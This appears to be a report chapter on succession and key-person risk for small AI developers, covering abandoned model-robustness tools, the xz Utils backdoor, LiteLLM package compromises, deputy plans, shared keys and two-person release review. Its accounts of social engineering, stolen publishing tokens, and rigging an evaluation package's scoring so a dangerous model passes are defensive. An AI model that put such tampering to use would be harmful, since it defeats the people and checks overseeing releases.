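### Abandoned tools for testing models

A maintainer's departure affects safety more directly if the project is a safety test. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, studied 28 free tools that test whether a model still behaves properly when somebody alters its inputs, often to fool it. They took 11 tools from an earlier comparison and found the other 17 by searching GitHub and checking 334 candidates by hand.

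On 21 January 2026, only five of the 28 tools were active, meaning that the main version of their code had changed within the past 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had set it to read-only. An inactive tool may be finished and still work well. But 12 of the 22 had last changed in 2023 or earlier, which is too long ago to be explained by a few quiet months.

The researchers also estimated how long such tools stay active. They couldn't simply average the lifetimes, because five tools were still active. Instead, they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that counts each tool for as long as they could observe it. Suppose one of ten tools goes quiet after a year, so nine-tenths survive that point. Two others are still active but only two years old, so they leave the count without being treated as failures. If one of the remaining seven goes quiet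 in its third year, six-sevenths survive that point, and the estimated chance of lasting three years is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

For the real tools, this gave a 30% chance of still being active after five years and a median of about 3.4 years before a tool went quiet. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 25.5% and 2.9 years, without explaining the difference. Few of the tools are old enough to show which figures are right, so the data support only a rough estimate that a quarter to a third stay active for five years. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), a similar study of tools that check models for unfair bias, found that 53% became inactive within three years.

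Popularity was a poor guide to which tools were still active. CleverHans had more stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) than any other tool in the robustness study, but it was last changed in 2023. PromptBench gained the most stars in 2023, and it is the one its owner has since made read-only.

These figures do not show that the tools failed because they had only one maintainer. Seven of the 28 had three contributors or fewer in their whole history, but CleverHans had 108. Most of the tools came from universities, and Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that work on such tools may fade once the related paper is published or the funding ends. In that case, the key person may simply have finished a doctorate.

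### Why this matters more to a small developer

A large laboratory can pay an engineer to repair an abandoned tool or write a new one. At the twelve-person developer, that job falls to the safety engineer, who already writes and runs every test.

An old tool can stop working with the latest version of PyTorch or some other package. This wastes time, but the failure is obvious and misleads nobody. It is worse if an outdated tool still runs. Suppose it tries 15 known ways of tricking a model, all from 2022 or earlier, and the company's new model resists every one. The safety engineer reports a perfect score, and then somebody breaks the model in its first week with a trick from 2025. Owotogbe and colleagues warn of this kind of false security. They recommend that anyone who uses a tool's results as evidence should record its exact version, the date of the test and whether anybody still maintains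 the tool.

The study covers only part of what a small developer needs. Only three of the tools were built mainly for large language models, and almost 90% of the attacks they support work by altering the input to a finished model. Tests for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking are a different kind of software, and may last for a longer or shorter time.

### How strangers wore down the maintainer of xz Utils

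Volunteers often need a rest. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped completely for a year or more. An exhausted maintainer who stays can be a bigger risk than one who leaves, because they badly need help and have little energy to check who is offering it.

Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a free set of file-compression programs that many Linux systems use. He and a few others designed its file format between 2005 and 2008. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, development was slow at times, and other people's proposed changes often went unanswered for a long time.

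*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and the project's history. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in a small, harmless improvement, then several more. The following April a stranger who signed as Jigar Kumar complained that Collin was too slow to accept Tan's changes, although Collin had already accepted four. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, asked in May whether anybody still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for his slowness and mentioned that Tan might take on a bigger role.

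The timeline lists seven emails from the two strangers between 22 April and 22 June. In early June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mainly because of long-term mental health problems. He reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. Six days later Kumar told him, "Right now you choke your repo." Ens offered sympathy about Collin's health, then suggested he hand over part of the work.

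On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a new version for the first time. In February 2024 Tan hid a back door in xz that would have let an attacker take over many Linux machines remotely. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems when the programmer Andres Freund found and reported it in late March.

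Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. LWN reports a widespread belief that someone created the accounts to push Collin into accepting another maintainer.

Maintainers get a lot of rude messages, so the rudeness of the emails to Collin did not give their senders away. Mensching (2024), in *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects*, found Collin's reply heartbreaking and saw the exchange as a small example of how people in open source usually treat one another. Genuine users could have sent almost the same emails, and Collin would then have been right to look for help.

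Collin also chose his helper reasonably, since Tan had done good work for over a year before getting direct access to the code. Two people now had the authority, knowledge and access to publish a release, which seemed to end the project's dependence on one person. But Collin had no employer or colleague who could find out who Tan was, and by the time Tan was publishing the releases, nobody was regularly checking them.

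An attacker could target a package for testing AI models just as patiently. They might not need a back door, because a small change to how the package scores answers could let a dangerous model pass.

### When an attacker needs only one account

Stealing an account is much quicker than spending two years earning a maintainer's trust. LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. Its developer is a company with a director of security, so the project doesn't rest on one volunteer. Attackers still published malicious versions twice in 2026.

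The first attack came on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports evidence that somebody had got into a maintainer's account on PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, and uploaded two versions directly, bypassing the company's release process. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a token, a kind of password that programs use, which leaked through Trivy, a tool LiteLLM was using to scan for security problems. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). Even so, they may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations (Ofonagoro, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, 2026).

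LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, authorised new maintainers and built a stricter release process. In October an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that in May somebody at the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and noted that the key should be cancelled, but nobody cancelled it.

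The internal tool held a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's code. The attacker also stole two engineers' tokens, then used one to start a release and the other to approve it. The company had relaxed its approval rule that week to speed up releases, but the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

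LiteLLM's staff noticed the malicious release a little over an hour after it went out. They had the PyPI version frozen by 6:23 a.m. California time, but the versions on a second site stayed up until 7:20 because colleagues first had to wake the people with access to it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins to see which AI models they gave access to. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

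Attackers targeted Mistral as well as LiteLLM. In May they published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package in a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages, LiteLLM noted at the time.

All these attacks affect who can carry out a release. If the founder of the twelve-person developer had installed the October version on the laptop that holds the company's Hugging Face password, the attacker could have published weights in the company's name without anyone there deciding to release them.

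A project with only one person who can publish stops when that person is absent, but giving more people access also gives a thief more accounts to try. If each account has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen rises from 2% with one account to about 18% with ten. A project can avoid some of this trade-off by ensuring that no single account can publish alone, provided that no single account can turn that protection off.

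### How often projects survive

There is also evidence that losing a core developer matters less than these cases suggest. Nourry and colleagues call the danger a myth in their title. Avelino and colleagues had studied the same danger in 2019 in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. Both teams used the file-based truck factor to identify each project's core group, then looked for periods of at least a year when nobody in it contributed. They counted a project as surviving if somebody new joined the core group afterwards.

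| | Nourry and colleagues | Avelino's 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 36,464 with at least 20 stars and 10 contributors | 1,932 very popular ones |
| Lost the whole core group at least once | 90% | 16% |
| Share of those that gained a new core developer | 27% | 41% |
| Lost the core group and never gained a new core developer | 65% of all projects | 10% of all projects |

The 2019 study is fairly reassuring, since only about one popular project in ten lost its core developers for good. People who had taken over a project said they did so mainly because they used it themselves, and a popular project has more users. Their main difficulties were a lack of time and getting permission to change the code, which a maintainer who has vanished cannot give.

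The larger study's findings are much less reassuring than its title. About two-thirds of its projects lost everyone in the core group and never found a replacement. The best argument for the title is that these losses usually come early. Among projects that lost their core group, 70% first did so within three years of starting, when few people are likely to have depended on them. Older projects and those with more contributors were more likely to recover. Some of the projects that nobody revived had probably already done all their developers wanted.

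The risk to a small AI developer therefore depends heavily on the kind of package it relies on. PyTorch would find new maintainers quickly. A testing tool that two doctoral students wrote for one paper is closer to the typical project in the larger study, and companies may keep using it long after the students have moved on.

### How a project can survive while its safety work lapses

Both studies measured whether somebody was still writing code, but a package can gain new features every week while nobody reads reports of security holes. A newcomer who takes over a package because they use it will naturally start with the parts they use. If that person adds support for new models to a testing tool but never adds new attacks, the tool counts as active by this measure while its tests become outdated.

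A year without contributions is also a sensible sign that somebody has left, but an urgent repair can't wait that long. Attackers were testing logins stolen through LiteLLM within hours. A project could leave a serious vulnerability open for eleven months and never appear in either study as having lost anyone. Nourry and colleagues cite another study, of 174 projects, in which those with higher turnover of core developers tended to fix bugs more slowly.

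Most rescues also leave a project as dependent on one person as before. In 96% of the rescues in the larger study, a single new core developer took over. That person may know the code less well than the original author and can burn out in the same way.

Checking for a healthy commit history would not have exposed the problem at xz either. If Collin had stopped completely in 2023, these methods might well have counted Jia Tan as the new core developer who saved the project. A company that relies on a safety tool would learn more by asking how long the last serious security report went unanswered, when somebody last added a new attack to the tool, and who checks the maintainer's changes.

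## Succession and cover for absence

During the second attack on LiteLLM, a malicious version stayed online longer than necessary because colleagues first had to wake the people with access. A deputy who was already awake and had a working login could have acted sooner. To cover for someone, a deputy needs written authority, knowledge they have practised using, and working access before the absence begins.

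### How cover fails

Suppose the founder of the twelve-person developer is on a long flight when users discover that the paid service is giving out instructions for making a nerve agent. Both service engineers are able to shut it down, but only the founder is allowed to make that decision. They can wait for the plane to land, or break a company rule and hope the founder approves. One sentence written in advance, authorizing a deputy to decide when the founder is absent, would spare them this choice. It should also specify when the deputy's authority begins, or colleagues may lose hours debating whether someone who hasn't answered a message counts as absent.

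A deputy with authority and access but no knowledge can be worse than no deputy, because without one the release would have to wait. In the earlier example, only the safety engineer knew that faulty marking software could make a dangerous model appear to pass. A deputy who had only read about the tests would have approved the model. The deputy can find such gaps by running every test on the last released model, without help, and comparing the results with the engineer's. In the example, the two scores would have differed while the engineer was still there to explain why.

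A deputy's access often fails without anyone noticing. A password may have expired, or the second login step may send a code to the absent person's phone. The deputy can test it by logging in and doing something harmless, such as publishing and withdrawing a test file.

A deputy replaces the usual decision-maker during an absence, whereas a second approver has to agree even when everybody is at work.

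### Handovers, holidays and sudden losses

In a planned handover, the successor can do the job for a few weeks while the outgoing person watches. Authority should then transfer on a fixed date, so that two people don't both think they are in charge, and the company should cancel any access the outgoing person no longer needs. The Qwen departures suggest that it is safer to train a deputy before moving responsibilities.

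During a short absence, the deputy should decide only what can't wait for the usual decision-maker to return. That excludes lasting changes, such as raising the score a model is allowed to reach on a test for dangerous capabilities.

The sudden loss of a key person often looks like a short absence at first, and colleagues may not know the difference for days. The deputy steps in either way, but after a permanent loss the company also has to recover access without the person's help, replace any keys they held and find a permanent successor. The deputy may not be the right person to do the job for years, even if they can keep things safe for two weeks.

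### The Linux plan for replacing Torvalds

More than 100 maintainers look after parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but their changes come together in one main repository, which Linus Torvalds normally manages. Others can do this work, as Greg Kroah-Hartman did in 2018 when he finished version 4.19 while Torvalds took a break (*Linux kernel project continuity*, Linux kernel documentation).

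The project added a written procedure only in January 2026. Williams (2026), in *Documentation*, the patch that introduced it, describes it as "a plan for a plan". It works as follows:

1. The procedure begins if the maintainers of the main repository become unwilling or unable to continue, and also can't or won't help arrange a transition.
2. The organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, a meeting of senior developers, takes charge. The backup is the chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board.
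3. Within 72 hours, the organiser opens a discussion with everyone invited to the last summit. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board chooses the participants instead.
4. Those people and the board meet as soon as possible, online or in person, at a time that lets as many as possible take part. They may bring in other maintainers.
5. Within two weeks, a representative tells the wider community what will happen next.

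The plan settles who will choose a successor and how quickly, but doesn't name one. Not naming one avoids an argument about the succession while Torvalds is still working, and a named heir might have left by the time the project needed one. But the plan doesn't define how long a silence must last before it counts as being unable to continue, or who decides when that point has been reached.

This approach suits Linux because many people already know the work, and two weeks without changes to the main repository would do little harm. It would suit a small AI developer much less well. The developer could delay a release for two weeks but would have to respond to an incident sooner. If only one person understood the safety tests, those meeting to choose a successor would have nobody qualified to pick.

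### Badges and successor settings for open-source projects

The Open Source Security Foundation offers free badges to projects that meet its standards for good practice. Its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Silver Badge)* requires a project to be able to continue "with minimal interruption" if any one person dies, falls ill or stops helping. Within a week of confirming the loss, the remaining members must be able to handle problem reports, accept changes and publish new versions. Someone who runs a project alone can meet this rule by leaving the keys in a lockbox and any legal rights, such as ownership of its domain name, in a will.

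A lockbox preserves access but not knowledge. A separate rule, a truck factor of at least two, covers knowledge better. It is only recommended for the silver badge, but OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Gold Badge)* requires it, along with at least two significant contributors who are not associated with each other.

Projects assess themselves, so a badge is more a public promise than an inspection result. The rules also offer little protection against a patient attacker. By 2023, xz Utils had two people who could publish releases and who had no visible connection to each other, so it might well have met these requirements, even though one of them was the attacker, Jia Tan.

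GitHub lets the owner of a personal account name a successor. GitHub's *Personal repository access and collaboration* explains that the successor can archive the owner's public repositories or transfer them to another account, but can't log in as the owner. The successor must wait seven days after presenting a death certificate, or 21 days after presenting an obituary. GitHub may also ask for photo identification and proof of the person's right to act. Relatives, collaborators and business partners can apply too, even if the owner named no successor.

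Naming a successor for a GitHub account is worth doing because it takes only a few minutes, but it helps only after the maintainer dies, not when they are in hospital or have stopped answering email. It also doesn't cover private repositories, where a company might keep its safety tests. A shared organisation account with at least two owners is better for any project that matters. It also protects the project if a maintainer leaves in anger and deletes their personal account, which on GitHub deletes every repository that account owns.

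### How regulated fields limit temporary cover

Some industries limit how long a company can leave a safety post empty. Three sets of rules do this in different ways.

American laboratories that handle anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous pathogens must each have a Responsible Official, whom the government approves after a security check. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a laboratory may also name alternates, who must have "the authority and control to ensure compliance" while they stand in. A laboratory that loses its official must notify the government immediately, and may continue to hold or use regulated pathogens or toxins only if it appoints another approved person.

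A laboratory in the Federal Select Agent Program does not have to name an alternate for its responsible official, but without one it has an urgent problem if the official suddenly leaves. The program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* says that a laboratory has only one official at a time and that a previously approved alternate must take over in an absence. The official must also run a drill at least once a year and record what went wrong, what the laboratory corrected and who took part. The program's *FAQ* adds that a laboratory which gives its official too little authority "has failed in one of its primary responsibilities".

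The manual also allows one person to be an alternate at several laboratories. Small AI developers could perhaps share a trained deputy for safety testing in the same way, although rival companies would have to trust the same person with their unreleased models.

Hospitals that treat patients with radioactive materials must have a Radiation Safety Officer with enough authority to stop unsafe operations. The current eCFR text lets a hospital use a temporary officer "for up to 60 days each year". The temporary officer must have the same qualifications as a permanent one, and the hospital must set out the temporary officer's authority in writing and notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within 30 days. If no one person is qualified for every type of treatment, the hospital can appoint several temporary officers at once. The permanent officer may delegate tasks to an associate, but not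 authority or responsibility, so an associate cannot automatically fill in when the officer is absent.

The NRC has found that 60 days is often too short to recruit a permanent officer, especially in rural or specialised hospitals. Its July 2026 proposal, *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, would raise the limit to 120 days. The limit is still 60 days because the final rule is not due until 31 March 2027, according to a timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

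In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) approves people before they take certain senior posts at financial firms. Under the FCA's *The 12-week rule* (2026), a firm can let someone without this approval cover a temporary or unforeseen absence for "less than 12 weeks in a consecutive 12-month period". A firm can use the rule if a manager suddenly falls ill, but not if the manager retires on a date agreed a year earlier. If the firm changes the stand-in after ten weeks, the 12 weeks don't start again, so the new one gets only two. The firm must check that each stand-in is fit for the job, and should keep "effective and up-to-date succession plans" for every senior manager.

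The FCA relaxed this rule on 24 April 2026. *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead*, a summary by the law firm CMS, explains that firms previously had 12 weeks both to apply for approval and to receive it. Now they have 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. This is fairer to firms when the regulator is slow, but a firm that applies in week eleven can keep an unapproved person in the post for months. Some firms wanted even more flexibility, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports similar calls in response to a parallel consultation by the regulator of banks and insurers.

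| | US pathogen laboratories | US medical radiation | UK financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stand in | An alternate whom the government has approved | Anyone with the full qualifications | Anyone the firm judges fit for the job |
| How long | No fixed limit | 60 days a year | Under 12 weeks in 12 months, or longer while an application is pending |
| Notice to the regulator | Immediately, if the official leaves | Within 30 days of the stand-in starting | Not routinely required for using the rule |

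The laboratories have the strictest rules on who can stand in, but they need no deadline because the alternate has already passed the same checks as the official. British firms can choose a stand-in more freely, so a deadline matters more. For a small AI developer, the quality of the deputy probably matters more than the exact length of the deadline. A deadline is still useful if releases stop when it expires, because that gives the founder a strong reason to hire somebody.

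No regulator enforces a time limit that a founder has set voluntarily, so the founder can extend it just before it expires. Publishing the limit in the company's safety framework, or writing it into a contract with a major customer, would at least make it harder to extend quietly. The AI industry also lacks an established qualification for running tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer has to judge for itself whether a deputy is competent.

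### Z.ai's emergency plan

Z.ai has made the most detailed public claim of emergency cover by a company with a small safety team. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, it ticked every item on a list of emergency measures, including a written plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and at least one full live drill in the past year. Z.ai also reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had successfully tested this in the past year.

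Z.ai reported this itself by ticking an answer that the institute had written, so the answer doesn't show who the commander is, whether that person has a deputy or what the drill revealed. OpenAI answered the same question in its own words and cited its 2025 withdrawal of a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, which outsiders could check.

If Z.ai's answer is accurate, its arrangements are good for models it hosts, but returning to an earlier version does not affect weights that other people have already downloaded.

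A round-the-clock roster is hard for a very small company. If the two service engineers at the twelve-person developer took alternate weeks, each would be on call for half the year, and a fortnight's holiday for one would leave the other on call for three weeks running. Four of the people who train models could join them, and each person would then be on call one week in six. These four would need to recognise a serious incident, shut down the service and wake somebody who understood it, but they wouldn't need to repair anything.

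### Who holds the keys

Giving more people access also gives attackers more accounts to steal. A developer can reduce this problem by giving people different permissions. Wrongly shutting down a service interrupts business for some hours, but publishing the wrong weights cannot be undone. It therefore makes sense to let many people stop a service but very few publish weights.

People who share custody of a key should not share a password. The American pathogen rules forbid staff to share passwords or keycards, and require laboratories to have a procedure for changing access after somebody leaves. With separate logins, a company can cancel one person's access without locking out everyone else, and can tell from its records who did what. OpenSSF also requires projects to keep the private key used to sign releases as genuine away from the site that distributes them. That way, a thief who stole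 only the publishing account could not produce a valid signature, though this helps only users who check signatures.

A company also needs a way to recover its accounts if the only administrator disappears. It can split a recovery key into three shares, each held by a different person, so that any two people can rebuild the key but one alone learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

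Suppose the key is the number 7. The company draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a random secret amount, say 4, with each step. The three people receive the heights after one, two and three steps, which are 11, 15 and 19. Anybody with the first two can work out that the line rises by 4 and trace it back to 7. One height alone fits a line from any starting point. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a single share gives no hint of the key.

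The table compares this with making copies. It assumes, as before, that each person is unreachable one day in ten, and that each copy or share has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year.

| Arrangement | Days on which the key is usable | Chance that a thief gets the key in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the key | 90% | 2% |
| Two people each have a copy | 99% | 4% |
| Three people each have a copy | 99.9% | 5.9% |
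| Three people have shares, and any two can rebuild it | 97.2% | 0.12% |

Splitting the key makes it safer and more available than leaving it with one person, although one attack on the company's computers could expose several shares at once, which reduces the benefit. Once two people have rebuilt the key, a full copy exists on somebody's machine, so they should replace the key after use. Rebuilding the key also takes time, so splitting works better for recovering an account than for shutting down a service in the middle of the night.

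### A one-page plan for the twelve-person developer

In this plan, the more senior service engineer stands in for the founder, and one of the six people who train models stands in for the safety engineer.

| Decision | Usual holder | Deputy | If neither answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve and publish a release | Founder | Senior service engineer | The release waits |
| Run and interpret the safety tests | Safety engineer | One model trainer | The release waits |
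| Change the result that stops a release | Founder | Senior service engineer, to make it stricter only | The old limit stays |
| Change the live prompts or filters | Either service engineer | The other service engineer | The old settings stay |
| Shut down the paid service | Person on call | Anyone else on the six-person rota | Anyone on site switches off the machines |
| Restart it after an incident | Founder | Senior service engineer | The service stays off |
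| Cancel a stolen key | Founder | Either service engineer | Two holders of the recovery key do it |

1. **Start.** A deputy takes over when a planned absence begins. In an incident, the deputy takes over if the usual holder misses two calls in 15 minutes. Otherwise, the deputy waits one working day.
2. **Limits.** Deputies may delay a release, tighten a safeguard or shut down the service. They may approve a release only if the model passes the existing tests, and they may not loosen a test or filter.
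3. **Leave.** A holder and their deputy never take leave at the same time.
4. **Keys.** Everyone has their own login. The senior service engineer's permission to publish stays off until cover begins. The founder turns it on before a planned absence. After a sudden one, two of the three people with shares of the recovery key turn it on. They are the founder, the safety engineer and the person who handles money and contracts.
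5. **Departures.** A service engineer cancels a leaver's logins on their last day and replaces every key they knew.
6. **Deadline.** Nobody covers a vacant post for more than 60 days. After that, releases stop until the company fills it. If the founder has gone, the directors choose a successor.
7. **Practice.** Twice a year, the deputies handle a mock release and a mock incident without help from the usual holders.

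By the earlier estimate, the founder and the safety engineer are both available on 81% of days. With a deputy for each, both roles are covered on about 98% of days. Releases would then have to wait on about seven days a year instead of 69, not counting any time needed to activate a deputy's access. Waiting may let a rival publish first, but that usually does less harm than releasing a model that nobody competent has checked.

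The senior service engineer now appears in most rows of the plan, so that person's departure would leave several roles without a deputy. The model trainer may be reluctant to fail a model that close colleagues built. In a company of twelve, it is hard to find a deputy with the right skills and no stake in the result.

### What the plan costs

The plan mostly requires staff time. Suppose the safety engineer spends ten days teaching the tests to the model trainer, and the two deputies each spend a day a month keeping in practice. With two half-day drills for five people, this comes to about 49 working days in the first year. Twelve people work roughly 2,600 days a year, so the plan would take a little under 2% of their time, and closer to 1% in later years. On-call pay would be extra.

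This somewhat understates the burden, because the days come from the people the company can least spare, and a founder may reasonably question having the only safety engineer teach for two weeks when there is a model to test. But losing that engineer without a deputy would probably delay releases by much longer, or lead the founder to release a model without proper tests.

Not every developer needs all of this. A hobbyist whose models are far below the frontier could name a GitHub successor and leave the important passwords with someone they trust. A volunteer group whose model many people rely on should at least have two administrators who know each other well and a written rule for who decides when one of them is away.

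## Review by a second person before a decision takes effect

The one-page plan keeps the twelve-person developer running when somebody is away, but on an ordinary day the founder can still publish a model without anyone else's agreement. Requiring a second approver would prevent this, though a second person often catches far fewer mistakes than one might hope.

### The steps of a two-person release

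The safety engineer first puts together an evidence file. It should identify the exact version of the weights and include the test results, the model's raw answers, the limits that would stop the release and any known faults in the tests. It should also compare the model with others that people can already download.

A reviewer then examines the full file, not just the summary, before hearing what the founder thinks. In the earlier example, the marking software mistakenly failed every answer to 30 of the 100 questions, right or wrong. If the model did about as well on those as on the rest, about eight correct answers would be marked wrong. A reviewer who reads ten answers chosen at random has a 58% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reading 30 raises the chance to 95% and would probably take an afternoon.

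The founder and the reviewer each record a yes or a no, with their reasons. The release goes ahead only if both have recorded a yes.

Finally, a small program enforces the rule. It holds the only password that can publish to the company's account, and it uploads a model only after both people have approved that exact file. It identifies the file by its hash, a short string calculated from the contents, which changes if anybody alters a single number in the weights. Without such a block, the rule depends on people remembering it, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. Changing the program should also take two people, or its administrator could switch the rule off alone. Each approver should confirm with a physical security key, because whoever attacked LiteLLM in October used a stolen token to approve a release.

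Two people should have to agree before anyone publishes weights, relaxes the limit that stops a release, loosens a live filter or changes a system prompt like Grok's. One person alone should be able to shut down the service, tighten a filter or restore the last approved settings.

### Rules that software projects already use

The Apache Software Foundation's *Release Policy* governs the volunteer-run software projects the nonprofit hosts. A release needs at least three votes in favour from the committee in charge of the project, and more votes for than against. Before voting yes, each member must download the signed source code onto their own hardware, verify the signatures, compile the code and test the result. Voting should stay open for at least 72 hours so that volunteers in every time zone can take part. A project can shorten this for reasons such as an urgent security fix, but it must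 explain why and report the exception to the foundation's board.

The Apache Software Foundation counts only explicit votes on a release, so it does not assume that the person managing the release votes yes. Each vote covers one fixed set of files, so nobody can get one version approved and then publish another.

One member of an Apache project can veto a code change by giving a technical reason, but no member can veto a release. This is sensible for ordinary software, since a project can follow a bad version with a corrected one. A developer can't fix a bad release of model weights that way, so one well-argued objection should be enough to stop the release. Apache Cassandra, a database project, already has a stricter rule for its releases, requiring three votes in favour and none against.

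SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for protecting software from tampering. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added levels for how a project manages its source code. For Level 4, the highest, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected version of the code, and one of them can be the change's author. If the author edits the change during the review, the reviewer must look again, and approval for one project doesn't carry over to another.

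SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an engineer asks an AI agent to write a change and then approves it, only one trusted person has agreed, so another person must also review it. A project can exempt an automated tool, but only if no single person can influence its code or identity. An agent that takes instructions from one engineer does not seem to qualify.

These rules work less well for model weights than for code. SLSA requires the system to show reviewers clearly what a change would do, and a programmer can read the changed lines of code. Nobody can learn how a model will behave by reading billions of weights, so the reviewer must rely on the evidence file and on testing the model.

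### How much a second person adds

Suppose a founder who understands the tests and a reviewer each miss 20% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of those faults (0.2 × 0.2). In practice, founders and reviewers often miss the same faults, perhaps because they trained at the same place or trust the same software.

The correlation, *ρ*, measures how closely their misses go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both people always miss the same faults. When each person misses a share *p* of faults, the correlation is

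*ρ* = (chance that both miss − *p*²) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*))

Rearranging this gives

chance that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Correlation | Chance that the reviewer misses a fault the founder missed | Chance that both miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 16% |
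| 1 | 100% | 20% |

A reviewer's independence can matter more than their skill. If a founder misses 20% of faults, a reviewer who misses 40%, but whose errors are independent of the founder's, reduces the share that both miss to 8%. A reviewer as skilled as the founder, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the founder's, reduces it only to 12%.

A reviewer who reports to the founder tends to add less. They usually learn about the model from the founder and hear the founder's opinion of it, which raises the correlation. They may also keep quiet about a fault they notice, because the founder sets their pay and can fire them, as OceanGate's chief executive did to people who objected. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the reviewer keeps quiet about 30% of the faults they notice. Of the faults the founder missed, the reviewer then notices 40% but reports only 28%. Serious faults get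 through 14.4% of the time, compared with 20% for the founder alone.

A second approver also blocks some safe releases. If each person wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, independently of the other, 19% of safe models will get an objection from at least one of them. Most of these mistakes only delay the release, since the founder can run more tests and ask again.

### What tests of double-checking found

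There seem to be no controlled tests of two-person approval for AI releases. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that dangerous industries in general trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a medicine before a patient receives it.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) covers 13 studies of double-checking, only three of them of good quality. One linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

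*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison as a classic. That comparison found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered in practice.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A researcher who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 of these doses when they double-checked and 71 when they didn't. These rates are high partly because they count any departure from hospital policy as an error. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the data were consistent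 with double-checking being associated with anything from a 35% fall in the odds of an error to a 21% rise.

The nurses checked independently, as the policy intended, for only 36 of the 3,563 doses (1%). For 92.5%, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug, which makes it easy for the second nurse to see what they expect. So the Sydney results provide little evidence about how well independent checks work, but a lot about how rarely busy people do them. A founder at an AI developer would compromise a check in the same way by sending the reviewer the test results with the message "Looks fine to me, can you approve?"

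Double-checking looked more useful where the hospital let nurses decide whether to do it. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which it was optional. They made 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 doses they handled alone. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to, though nurses who choose an extra check may also be more careful in general.

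In a trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses, working in pairs, spent two hours giving medicines to simulated patients, with deliberate errors hidden among the doses. They caught 66.3% of the errors when one nurse checked alone and 77.7% when two checked independently. Experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%, while those with less than five years' experience went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a fall that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced nurses seem to have relied on their partners, because they caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

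Based on these figures, a correlation of 0.5 seems realistic. Nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so pairs would have missed about 11% if their misses were independent. The pairs actually missed 22.3%, which the formula converts to a correlation of about 0.5. Some of that correlation may come from reduced effort instead of shared blind spots, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

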